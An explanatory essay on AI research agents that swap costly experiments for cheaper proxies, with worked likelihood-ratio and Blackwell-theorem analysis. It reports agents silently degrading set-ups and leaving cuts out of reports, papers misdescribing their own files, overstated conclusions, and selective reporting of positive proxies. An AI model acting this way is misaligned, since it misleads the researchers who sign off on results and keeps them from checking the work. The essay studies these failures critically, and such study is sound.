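# When AI Research Assistants Swap Costly Experiments for Cheaper Evidence

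## What it means to swap a costly experiment for a cheaper one

AI systems now do much of the day-to-day work of machine-learning research, including writing code, running experiments, reading the results and drafting the write-up. Many experiments in the field are expensive, but for almost any of them there is a cheaper one that bears on the same question. When an AI system runs the cheaper experiment, the evidence may be nearly as strong as the expensive one would have given, or so weak that it should hardly change anyone's mind, and the write-up can look much the same in both cases.

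In a hypothetical example, a team is studying a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word-fragment after another. The model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. The team has found an internal feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, that seems to go with confident guessing. They want to know whether switching the feature off makes the model give fewer false answers. To test this directly, they would run the model on the same 2,000 conversations with the feature on and with it off, then have people check all 4,000 answers. If each answer took five minutes to check, one person would need more than eight working weeks.

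The team hands the question to an AI system instead and has a report the next morning. Overnight, the system took a different model with only 2 billion parameters, found a feature in it that looked similar, and ran the model on 50 prompts. Another language model marked the answers true or false. The system estimated the effect of the feature using gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the feature changed slightly. It never switched the feature off. The report concludes that switching off the feature reduces false answers.

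The AI system in this story is a research agent, meaning it plans, runs and reports experiments with little human help. The target claim is the statement the team wants to support or refute, here that switching off this feature makes the 70-billion-parameter model give fewer false answers, as judged by people. The target experiment is the costly one that would test this claim directly, here the 2,000 conversations with human checkers. A proxy is what the agent ran instead, and a swap is the replacement of the target experiment with the proxy, whether or not anyone is told about it.

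None of these words implies a fault. The small model might behave like the large one, and the target experiment is itself imperfect, since human checkers make mistakes and 2,000 conversations are only a sample. But the report's conclusion is about a large model and human judgement, and the agent gathered no evidence about either.

### Models, training runs and what they cost

A training run sets the values of a model's parameters. The computer feeds the model a great deal of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. According to *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), a run in deep learning, the branch of AI that includes language models, often lasts hours to days, and a researcher may train a model, check the result and make adjustments hundreds of times before submitting one paper.

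Each run also involves chance. A random seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models and scores, so a single run isn't enough to tell a real improvement from a lucky seed. Researchers can address this by repeating the run with several seeds, but each repeat takes the compute of a full run.

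Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark is already a stand-in for what people want the model to do, and sometimes a poor one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

The invented example comes from interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts do. Some interpretability methods only record when each part is active. Others intervene by changing a part and observing the effect.

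The computation a standard language model needs for each fragment of text grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so the large model in the example needs about 35 times as much computation as the small one. At the common two bytes per parameter, it also takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4 for the small model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave its research agents a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory for the main experiments. The small model runs easily on that processor, but the large one fits only if it is compressed, which changes the model being studied.

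### Research agents in late 2026

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under people's direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models explain only some unknown part of the rise. Anthropic's comparable figure is that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision.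 That figure is based partly on ratings by Claude itself, an automatic grader used in place of people.

Agents can also go from a topic to a finished paper. Zhang and colleagues gave three off-the-shelf coding agents 13 computer-science topics and got back 117 papers, at about $9 each. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave each agent six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for graphics processors to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, included a stronger model released since then, GPT-6 Astra, among nine agents that wrote 135 follow-up papers in the natural sciences and scientific computing. None met every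 condition the scientists had set.

The invented team's request is an ordinary one, because people now delegate interpretability work to AI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent that runs experiments on each component of a model with a language model that reads a fixed batch of results and writes its interpretation in one pass. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search for features that correspond to given concepts.

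Proxies take fewer resources than full experiments, which is the obvious reason for agents and their users to favour them. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments still account for a major part of the computation in autonomous research. Its system runs a low-compute pilot when past experience does not settle whether a full experiment is worth running. *AutoRL* (2026) describes two systems that use such experiments as a first stage. One, ImproveAnyTask, tries out its code on small samples of real data and short training runs before it commits to a full run. The other learns from low-compute experiments which compute-intensive configurations to choose. An agent may also shrink an experiment simply because that is often the quickest way to clear an error when a program runs out of memory or time.

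Price can't be the whole explanation, though, because an agent with money to spare may still run the small experiment. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could see their own spending and were encouraged to use what remained, yet they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They had dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues reran one agent's work on faster processors, and the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

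### What a swap can change

Saving memory doesn't always mean swapping one experiment for another. An agent that runs out of memory while training an image model can process fewer images at a time and add up the results before each adjustment to the model, which leaves the experiment essentially unchanged. If it instead shrinks every image from 256 pixels a side to 64, it is studying a different task. The auditing software in *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) permits the smaller batches but forbids the smaller images.

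The mildest change is to use less data, such as fewer prompts, runs or seeds. Suppose the invented agent had kept the large model, the human checkers and the real on-off comparison, and had cut only the number of conversations. If the true rate of false answers is p, a sample of n answers measures it with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a rate of 20%, that is about 0.9 percentage points with 2,000 answers and 5.7 points with 50. A real fall from 20% to 15% would be clear in the large sample but could easily be missed in the small one. Zhang and colleagues classed about half of their 117 papers as underpowered, meaning that the experiments were too small or too narrow to detect an effect reliably, for reasons such as using a single small dataset, one model size or one seed. When only the amount of data is cut, researchers can calculate the loss of precision and reverse it by collecting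 more data of the same kind.

When the swap is in the system studied, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't make up for it. Running two million prompts through the 2-billion-parameter model would show very precisely how that model behaves, but not whether the result carries over to the large model. This is the problem of transfer, and a result can fail to transfer at all. In Yu and colleagues' reproductions of published work, agents ran a comparison at small scale and found that simple networks beat U-Net, a well-known design for image analysis, which was the reverse of the published claim. An agent that trusted its small run would have reported that the claim was refuted.

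A swap can also change what is measured. In the invented example, a gradient estimate replaces an intervention, and a model's verdicts replace people's. It would have been even easier to check only whether the feature is more active when the answers are false. That correlation could hold even if the feature did nothing to cause the false answers, just as a smoke alarm is more active during fires but doesn't cause them. *SAEScientist-Bench* therefore scores a feature both on how strongly and selectively it responds to a concept and on how steering with it changes the model's text.

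Automatic graders are now so common that few people think of them as substitutes. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) treats them as one case of a recurring pattern, in which a learned signal replaces an expensive ground truth, and notes the known danger that a system tuned hard against an imperfect grader gets worse at the real task. Zhang and colleagues show how weakly such a grader can distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. They took 200 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Human reviewers' average scores for the two halves differ by 1.52 points on a ten-point scale, while an automatic reviewer's differ by 0.25. The gap is wide, although the comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers because the conference used their scores in deciding which papers to accept.

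Finally, the agent can answer a different question. Suppose the invented report had shown that switching off the feature makes the model express more doubt. This is easy to measure and sounds relevant, but a model can hedge every sentence and still get the facts wrong. In a real case from Kirgis and colleagues, an agent had to design a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built on. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found no advantage in them, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had answered a question about a few statistics but reported the result as an answer about all of them. The line between changing the quantity and changing the question is not sharp. A workable test is whether anyone would still call the result, if it were perfectly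 precise, an estimate of the thing in the target claim.

A single study can involve several swaps. In one night, the invented agent changed the data, the system and the quantity being measured. Its conclusion holds only if the small sample is representative, the small model resembles the large one, the gradient estimate matches a real intervention and the grader's judgments match people's. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result still supports the claim by comparing how probable the result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

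### Declared and undeclared swaps

An agent declares a swap if it states in its report what it replaced and limits its conclusion to what it tested. To distinguish its result from the target claim, the invented agent could have written that, in a 2-billion-parameter model, a gradient estimate on 50 prompts suggests that switching off a similar feature would make the model less likely to give answers that a grader model marks as false.

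An undeclared swap leads readers to assume that the target experiment took place, whether or not anyone intended to deceive them. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the agent was supposed to start from a pre-trained version of PEGASUS, a text-summarising model, but the download failed. The agent trained the model from scratch instead, which made the comparison with the published results meaningless. They found agents quietly degrading the experimental set-up in 6 of 30 runs, often by cutting training to stay within resource limits and leaving the cut out of the final report. Other swaps are partly declared, with the smaller experiment recorded in the code or an appendix but the larger claim stated in the abstract.

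Disclosing a swap doesn't strengthen the experiment, but it changes how much weight readers give the evidence. A paper can have weak evidence and still describe it accurately. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of Codex's papers underpowered, but found a mismatch between the paper and the underlying files in only 5%. Codex often labelled its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, so readers could often tell when its evidence was weak. For Kimi Code the figures were 82% and 77%, so many of its papers presented weak evidence under a false description. Lee and colleagues count unauthorised scope reduction (fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim) among their agents' recurring habits, but grant that such changes can be reasonable in research.

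### What is different when an agent does it

Human researchers make all of these swaps, and some of the field's standard methods are swaps of this kind. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) lists several. DoReMi uses a small proxy model to choose the mixture of training data before anyone trains the larger model. Researchers use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation, to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. The bad habits are old as well. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) names hypotheses invented after the results are in, outcomes switched midway and selective reporting, and does not claim that any of them are new.

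Agents now do more research and do it faster. The Rundown AI reports that agent use at OpenAI in October came to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Each agent makes small decisions about what to run, and no researcher can follow all of those decisions. Zhang and colleagues' agents took about 4 to 13 hours on average to go from topic to paper, and they spent almost none of that time revising their work.

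The larger difference may be in what readers can check. A mathematician who doubts a proof has the whole argument on the page, though errors may still be found only after publication. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI published a batch of AI-produced mathematics on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Someone reading an experimental paper must open the code and logs to learn whether the paper describes the work accurately. All three of Zhang and colleagues' agents scored 0.4 to 0.9 points lower with reviewers who could inspect those files than with the automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscript. The reviewers differed in other ways too, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. People who could check the files are also short of time. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes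 more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

When an AI agent working unattended chooses to run a smaller version of an experiment, the person who puts their name on the result may never learn about that choice. A scientist who makes the same choice herself knows she made it, remembers why, and can explain it to colleagues who ask.

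## How to measure the evidence a swap gives up

The overnight report and the eight-week study could end with the same sentence, that switching off the feature reduces false answers, yet a reader should believe it more after the study. The likelihood ratio puts a number on how much more:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

A result with a ratio of 1 is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should change nobody's mind. Ratios above 1 support the claim and ratios below 1 count against it. To update their belief, a reader converts their starting probability, called the prior, into odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio. A prior of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so after a result with ratio L the claim's probability is L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a ratio of 3 and 25% for a ratio of 1/3. A reader who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would need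 a ratio of 9 to reach even odds.

Some people dispute this measure of evidence. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the Error Statistics blog, notes that defenders of the measure usually apply it only to simple hypotheses, which fix the probability of every result. The team's claim isn't simple, because it covers a fall in false answers of one percentage point as well as a fall of ten, and an experiment is much more likely to detect the larger fall. Any single figure for P(result | claim true) is therefore an average over the effects someone thinks plausible. The philosopher Ian Hacking also came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that calibration can fix this problem. The problem matters less for a swap, because both experiments test the same claim and their ratios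 multiply the same prior odds.

### A $10,000 experiment and a $500 one

Suppose the team's target experiment costs $10,000 and comes out positive with probability 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. All figures in this example are invented. A positive result has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 and raises a 50% prior to 95%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and lowers the same prior to just under 10%.

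The proxy costs $500 a run. This time the agent does switch the feature off, but in the 2-billion-parameter model. S is the statement that switching it off reduces false answers in that model. A run comes out positive with probability 0.80 if S is true and 0.10 if S is false.

The team wants to know about the large model, though, so it also matters how closely S goes with the claim. Say that S holds with probability 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.30 if the claim is false. A positive run can then come about in two ways, by detecting a real effect in the small model or by a false alarm:

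P(positive | claim true) = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.695

P(positive | claim false) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

The ratio is 0.695/0.31 = 2.24, which moves the 50% prior to 69%. As evidence for S, the same run has a ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8, so it is much weaker evidence about the large model than about the small one. Roche and Shogenji prove in *Dwindling Confirmation* that if a result bears on a claim only through some intermediate statement, it supports the claim less than it supports that statement. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* illustrates the same problem in court with a witness who places the defendant at the scene. The jury has to judge whether the defendant was there before it can consider what being there implies.

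### Running the proxy again

At $500 a run, the obvious remedy is to repeat the proxy. Suppose each run uses fresh conversations, so that the runs are independent once S is fixed. After n positive runs in a row the ratio is

(0.85 × 0.80ⁿ + 0.15 × 0.10ⁿ) / (0.30 × 0.80ⁿ + 0.70 × 0.10ⁿ)

Two positive runs give a ratio of 2.74, and three give 2.82. As n grows, the terms with 0.10ⁿ become negligible, the 0.80ⁿ cancels, and the ratio approaches 0.85/0.30 = 2.83. More positive runs cannot raise the ratio above this limit, which corresponds to a probability of 74%. If the team spent the whole $10,000 on twenty runs, it would learn almost nothing about the claim after the first three.

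Repetition removes the noise in measuring S but not the gap between S and the claim. It is therefore wrong to multiply 2.24 by itself for each new positive run, because the runs are not independent evidence about the large model. With four positives, this would give a ratio of 25, apparently better than the target experiment for a fifth of the price, but the true ratio is 2.83.

The model of medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) has a similar ceiling. It includes a bias term u, the share of analyses that should have been negative but are reported as positive. Even with no random error, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/u, which is 10 for a bias of 10%. Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that such a model amounts to claiming that "no study or combination of studies can ever provide convincing evidence". Ioannidis (2007) denies claiming this,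 but keeps the cap and argues that researchers must first reduce the bias.

The objection is good when the studies come from different teams using different methods, since their biases may differ. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication then makes a finding more likely to be true. The objection is much weaker when one proxy is run twenty times, because the gap is the same in every run.

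### Rejecting and confirming

The same proxy can give stronger evidence against the claim than for it. If enough runs come back negative to establish that S is false, the ratio is 0.15/0.70 = 0.21. This shifts the odds against the claim by a factor of 4.7, compared with at most 2.83 in its favour, and lowers the 50% prior to 18%. Three negative runs are enough to bring the ratio down to 0.23.

The reason is that the small model shows the effect (S) 85% of the time when the claim is true, but still 30% of the time when it is false. The effect's presence is therefore only weak evidence for the claim, and its absence counts against the claim more strongly. A proxy of this kind is better at rejecting a claim than confirming it whenever the two link probabilities add up to more than 1. With link probabilities of 0.70 and 0.15, the asymmetry reverses, and S firmly present would give a ratio of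 4.7, while S firmly absent would give only 0.35.

An agent could reasonably use the original proxy to decide which ideas to drop before spending $10,000 on any of them, although it would wrongly drop 15% of the true ones even if it measured S perfectly. Using the same proxy to announce that an idea works would be much harder to defend.

### A closer link

Now suppose S holds with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The runs cost the same and are just as noisy, but the small model is a much better guide to the large one.

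| Positive runs in a row | Cost | Ratio with link 0.85 / 0.30 | Ratio with link 0.95 / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 2.24 | 5.67 |
| 2 | $1,000 | 2.74 | 14.7 |
| 3 | $1,500 | 2.82 | 18.3 |
| No limit | – | 2.83 | 19.0 |

Three positive runs now give a ratio of about 18.3 for $1,500, matching a positive result from the target experiment. This comparison somewhat overstates the proxy's value, because when a claim is true, all three runs are positive only 49% of the time, whereas the target experiment detects it 90% of the time. Two positives and one negative give a ratio of about 8.

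The write-up of three positive runs would look the same whether the small model tracks the large one closely or loosely. To find out how closely it does, researchers need cases in which someone has measured both. Medical researchers use this approach to validate a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

Even a close link doesn't protect against a fault that all the runs share. If there is a 1% chance that a bug in the agent's code makes every run come out positive whatever the model does, three positives give a ratio of 13.5 instead of 18.3. The ratio peaks there, and twenty positives out of twenty give only about 2. A working proxy misses a real effect one time in five, so getting twenty positives in a row is evidence of the bug.

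*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same pattern in police line-ups. It assumes a 50% prior probability of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect. In a biased line-up, nine in ten witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. The probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree, and past a certain point each further identification lowers it.

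Agents often use one automatic grader for several experiments, which gives those experiments another shared source of error. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model a single instrument that tests two separate consequences of a hypothesis and is either perfectly reliable or no better than a randomiser. In this model, a second positive report can make the hypothesis less likely than it was after the first.

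Suppose the grader has an even chance of working and, if broken, passes 80% of what it grades. Each consequence holds with probability 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The first positive report raises a 50% prior to 56%, but the second lowers it to 53%, because two unlikely successes suggest that the grader is broken. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* criticises this model's assumption that an instrument works either perfectly or not at all. It allows for random error in reliable instruments and partial bias in unreliable ones, and finds a considerably smaller range of cases in which varied evidence is not the better choice.

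### Trying five proxies and reporting one

So far the reader has seen every run. Suppose instead that the agent tries five proxies, perhaps each using a different small model, and reports one positive result but leaves out the other four results. Each proxy is as good as the original, with a ratio of 2.24 for a positive result. Assume the proxies are independent given the claim, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one proxy's result doesn't help predict another's.

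If the agent would have reported a positive result whenever it found one, the reader has learned only that at least one of the five came out positive:

P(at least one positive | claim true) = 1 − 0.305⁵ = 0.997

P(at least one positive | claim false) = 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.844

The ratio falls from 2.24 to about 1.18, so the 50% prior rises only to 54%. A false claim would have produced something to report 84% of the time.

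The full record might support the claim strongly or contradict it, and the agent's report would read the same either way. Five positives out of five would give a ratio of about 57. One positive and four negatives would give 0.09, or nearly 12 to 1 against the claim. Statisticians disagree about whether selection weakens evidence in principle or only when the reader can't see it. In this calculation, the loss comes from the four results left out.

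Ioannidis's formula for several teams working on one question has the same structure. If each study has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a single positive study has a ratio of 12. Learning only that at least one of ten such studies was positive gives a ratio of about 2.5. Goodman and Greenland point out that extra studies do not reduce the value of each individual study, and they are right when every result is available. Ioannidis replies that his calculation concerns the chance that at least one study claims a finding, which is what matters when teams highlight only their successes. An agent that can quickly run five proxies can create the same situation on its own if it highlights only the positive results.

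### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

A likelihood ratio describes the evidence from one particular result. Before running anything, a team would like to compare experiments across all the results they might produce. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, sets a demanding standard for this. One experiment is more informative than another if seeing its result lets someone decide at least as well, on average, as seeing the other's would, whatever the decision and however bad each kind of mistake would be.

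The theorem connects this standard to noise. Write x for the target experiment's result and y for the proxy's. The proxy is a noisy copy of the target experiment, or a "garbling", if there are fixed probabilities g(y | x) such that

P(y | claim) = Σₓ g(y | x) P(x | claim)

both when the claim is true and when it is false. The important condition is that g is the same in both cases. Someone who had the target result could then imitate the proxy with a weighted coin, without knowing anything more about the claim. Blackwell's theorem states that the target experiment is at least as informative as the proxy exactly when such a g exists. Blackwell proved the full equivalence for two hypotheses in 1951, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended it to experiments with any number of outcomes, after Sherman and Stein had settled the finite case.

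One half of the theorem is easy to see. Anyone who has x can toss the coin to produce a y, then do whatever they would have done with the proxy, so they can't be worse off with x. One run of a noisy copy can therefore never be more informative than one run of the original. The data-processing inequality is a closely related fact from information theory, and *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a new general version of it as part of a mathematical language for automating science.

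In the worked case with the weaker link, the coin turns a positive target result into a positive proxy result with probability 0.74, and a negative one into a positive with probability 0.29. This reproduces the proxy's probabilities of 0.695 and 0.31. The ranking depends only on the probabilities, so it holds even though the small model's result does not actually come from the large model's.

For experiments with two outcomes, Blackwell also gives a quick test, which compares the probabilities of the claim after each outcome, starting from a 50% prior. One experiment is more informative than another if its high probability is at least as high and its low probability is at least as low. The target experiment leads to 95% or 10%, while one run of the weaker-link proxy leads to 69% or 31%. Even perfect knowledge of S would lead to 74% or 18%, which is still inside the target's range. So with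 the weaker link, a single run of the target experiment beats any number of proxy runs for every possible decision, leaving cost aside.

Cost can reverse the ranking when the proxy is closely linked to the target. One run of the 0.95/0.05 proxy puts the probability of the claim at 85% after a positive result or 21% after a negative one, so the target experiment is still more informative per run. But if the team does nine proxy runs and takes the majority result, that result is positive with probability 0.931 if the claim is true and 0.0499 if it is false. Both error rates are lower than the target experiment's, and the nine runs cost $4,500, less than half its price.

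### When the proxy is not a noisy copy

Checking a random 50 of the 2,000 conversations is a garbling of checking them all, because anyone with the full set of results could pick 50 at random and discard the rest. Many other proxies aren't garblings, because they carry information that the target experiment lacks. An automatic grader with access to a database may catch false statements that human checkers miss. Twenty small training runs with different seeds show how much the result varies with the seed, which one large run can't show.

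A cheap experiment might come out positive with probability 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. Its result is usually negative, which only lowers a 50% prior to 41%. A positive result raises that prior to 97%, higher than the target experiment can. Neither experiment is a noisy copy of the other, so the theorem does not rank them. A team might prefer the cheap experiment if it must avoid false announcements, but would prefer the target experiment if it must not overlook a real effect.

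A proxy that compares poorly with the target experiment can still be worth running alongside it. If their errors are independent given whether the claim is true, positive results from both give a combined likelihood ratio of 18 × 2.24, or about 40. A proxy result copied from the target's result would add no evidence.

Repetition can also rank experiments that the theorem leaves unranked. Blackwell showed that if one run of A is more informative than one run of B, then n independent runs of A are more informative than n of B. He asked whether the reverse also holds, and it does not. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) works out when large samples of A are more informative than equally large samples of B, even though single runs are not comparable. For two hypotheses, and apart from borderline cases, A must score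 higher on all the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart the two hypotheses' predictions are.

The answer can change again if the experimenter decides after each run whether to continue, as a research agent easily can. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, compare two ways of buying labels for a true-or-false question. Crowd labels are right 75% of the time, while expert labels are blank 90% of the time and otherwise right 99.9% of the time. With exactly twenty labels, the crowd has the lower error rate, 0.9% against 6.1%. If the buyer can instead keep buying labels until the evidence is clear, using twenty on average, expert labels have the lower error rate, 0.0005% against 0.0017%.

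With this freedom to stop, the long-run value of an experiment depends on its average evidence per run, measured as the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When the claim is true, this average is 2.38 for the $10,000 target experiment and 0.31 for one run of the weaker-link proxy. Per dollar, the proxy appears to give about 2.6 times as much evidence. But Li and Liu's result assumes that runs are independent given the claim, and runs on the same small model are not. The 0.31 is correct only for the first run, and an agent that counted it for every repeat would keep paying for evidence it already had.

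## The view that cheaper experiments are better research

A team that spends $10,000 testing one idea gives up whatever it could have learned from twenty $500 experiments. People who treat economy as a research skill therefore judge a team by how much it discovers for its money. By that measure, a cheap proxy can be worth more than an experiment that gives stronger evidence.

Suppose the invented team has twenty candidate features and $60,000, and switching off two of the twenty would reduce false answers. With the target experiment alone, the team can test six features picked at random, and it will find 0.54 real effects on average. Alternatively, it can spend $10,000 to run the weaker-link proxy once on every feature. About seven will come out positive, and the remaining $50,000 pays for the target experiment on five of them. The team then finds about 0.90 real effects on average. If the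 two experiments err independently, its findings are also more trustworthy, because a feature that passes both is real 82% of the time, compared with 67% for a randomly chosen feature that passes the target experiment.

### Successive halving

An algorithm called successive halving does this screening in several rounds. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for finding the best of several options on a fixed budget. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model. The algorithm gives every candidate the same small amount of training, drops the worse half, gives the rest more training, and repeats until one candidate remains.

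A common variant keeps the best third each time. With 27 candidates and a full training run that costs 27 units, it goes as follows:

1. Train all 27 candidates for 1 unit each and keep the best 9.
2. Train those 9 for 3 units each and keep the best 3.
3. Train those 3 for 9 units each and keep the best one.
4. Train that one for the full 27 units.

Each round uses 27 units, so the total is 108, compared with 729 for training all 27 candidates in full. If the survivors can resume training instead of restarting, the total falls to 81.

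This method assumes that early rankings persist. The candidate that would perform best after full training must rank in the top third at every cut, including the first, which comes after only a twenty-seventh of that training. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each of the three cuts, it reaches the full run 73% of the time. But learning curves can cross. A high learning rate, which makes large adjustments at each step, often improves a model quickly and then stalls, while a lower one starts slowly and ends up ahead. The first cut would then keep the wrong candidate, and repeating it with new seeds would not help, for the same reason that repeating proxy runs eventually stops improving the estimate. The team would probably never notice, because it would not train the dropped candidates any further.

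*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) hedges against this by running successive halving several times. Some rounds start with many candidates and very short runs, and others with a few candidates and long runs. This takes more compute, but a candidate that improves slowly at first gets a fairer chance in the rounds with long first runs.

### Predicting a result instead of running the experiment

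An accurate prediction would take even less compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* tests whether a language model can predict the outcome of an experiment. The researchers collected 2,653 real experiments from nine research settings. Together, the experiments had used 171,862 hours on H100s, graphics processors common in AI research. Each experiment changed part of a standard recipe, such as the optimizer or the training data, and measured the gain or loss. The language model, Claude Opus 5 in most tests, predicted the gain from a written description of the setting and the proposed change.

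The researchers scored the predictions by comparing the predicted ranking of the experiments with the real one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across five settings, the correlation averaged 0.506 when the model had no past results to read and 0.774 when it could read results from the same setting. Results from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.628 to 0.729 in five pretraining settings. The researchers then ran an eight-round research programme in which the model received sixteen new ideas each round and chose three to run. Past results from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and results from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

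In one case, a language model correctly predicted a result that simple statistics got wrong. The Nanochat setting already used an optimizer called Muon, and someone proposed a variant of it. A method that averages over similar past experiments predicted an improvement, because switching to Muon-like optimizers had mostly helped in other settings. Even without past results, the language model predicted that the variant would be worse by 0.035 bits per byte, and it was worse by 0.036.

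The models in the five pretraining settings all had between 100 and 190 million parameters, so the study shows that knowledge carries over between small models with different recipes, but it does not test predictions from small models to large ones. The past results were also expensive, and would cost about $430,000 at $2.50 an hour for an H100. A laboratory that has already run such experiments for other reasons can reuse them for almost nothing.

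Wei and colleagues combine prediction with small pilots in a system called Experimental Experience Modeling. After each experiment, their agent stores its actions, the results and a short lesson about when the finding applies and how to use resources in future. The agent consults these lessons when deciding whether a new direction deserves a full experiment, and runs a pilot of at most 120 seconds only when the lessons leave a gap. Wei and colleagues intend the pilot only to inform that decision, not to be a small version of the full experiment.

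On 25 machine-learning topics, the system scored 0.674, against 0.596 for the best rival, and used 11.4% fewer tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Its score fell to 0.565 without the pilots and to 0.506 without the stored experience. Its largest gain over the rival was in whether the results supported the system's conclusions, so deciding from short pilots did not make the final conclusions worse. However, a language model did the scoring, and the efficiency comparison covers only tokens, so it doesn't show how much experimental computation the pilots saved.

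Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, train an agent to learn from experiments that take little compute how to configure ones that take much more. They recorded the results of more than a million processor-hours of experiments in a table, so the agent could look up the outcome of a training run in seconds. The table covers choices of model architecture, pretraining hyperparameters, reinforcement-learning hyperparameters and training data mixture. They trained the agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the small and medium experiments, then gave it between one and five attempts at configuring larger ones. Its average regret, measured on a scale from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst, was 0.247 before training and 0.035 after.

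The best settings shift with scale, so the agent couldn't succeed just by copying those from the smaller experiments. In those experiments, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. The test was a model with 536 million parameters and ten times as much training data. Before training, the agent reasoned that more data calls for a higher rate and chose 0.0055, the highest available. After training, it had learned that larger models need lower rates and that more data allows slightly higher ones. It chose 0.00195, which gave a result 0.67% better. The cheap experiments were useful because there were enough of them, at different sizes, to show a trend.

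Guo and colleagues estimate that their approach would cut total computing costs 3.6-fold over 30 configuration tasks. They had far fewer than 30 tasks to test, so they extrapolated the figure from average costs.

### TasteVal

These methods save resources, but they don't show how well an agent decides for itself which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure this judgment, which researchers often call "taste". They define the experimental part of taste as compute efficiency, so better taste has the same effect as more processors. Under this definition, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computation has twice the expert's taste.

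TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, including pretraining, fine-tuning and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one task that they left out of TasteVal. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score measures how well that model predicts unseen text in all nine languages.

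The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and decides what to conclude from the results. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs all the experiment code and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers should come from their choice of experiments rather than their programming. To check that this split doesn't hurt performance, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs and found no detectable difference.

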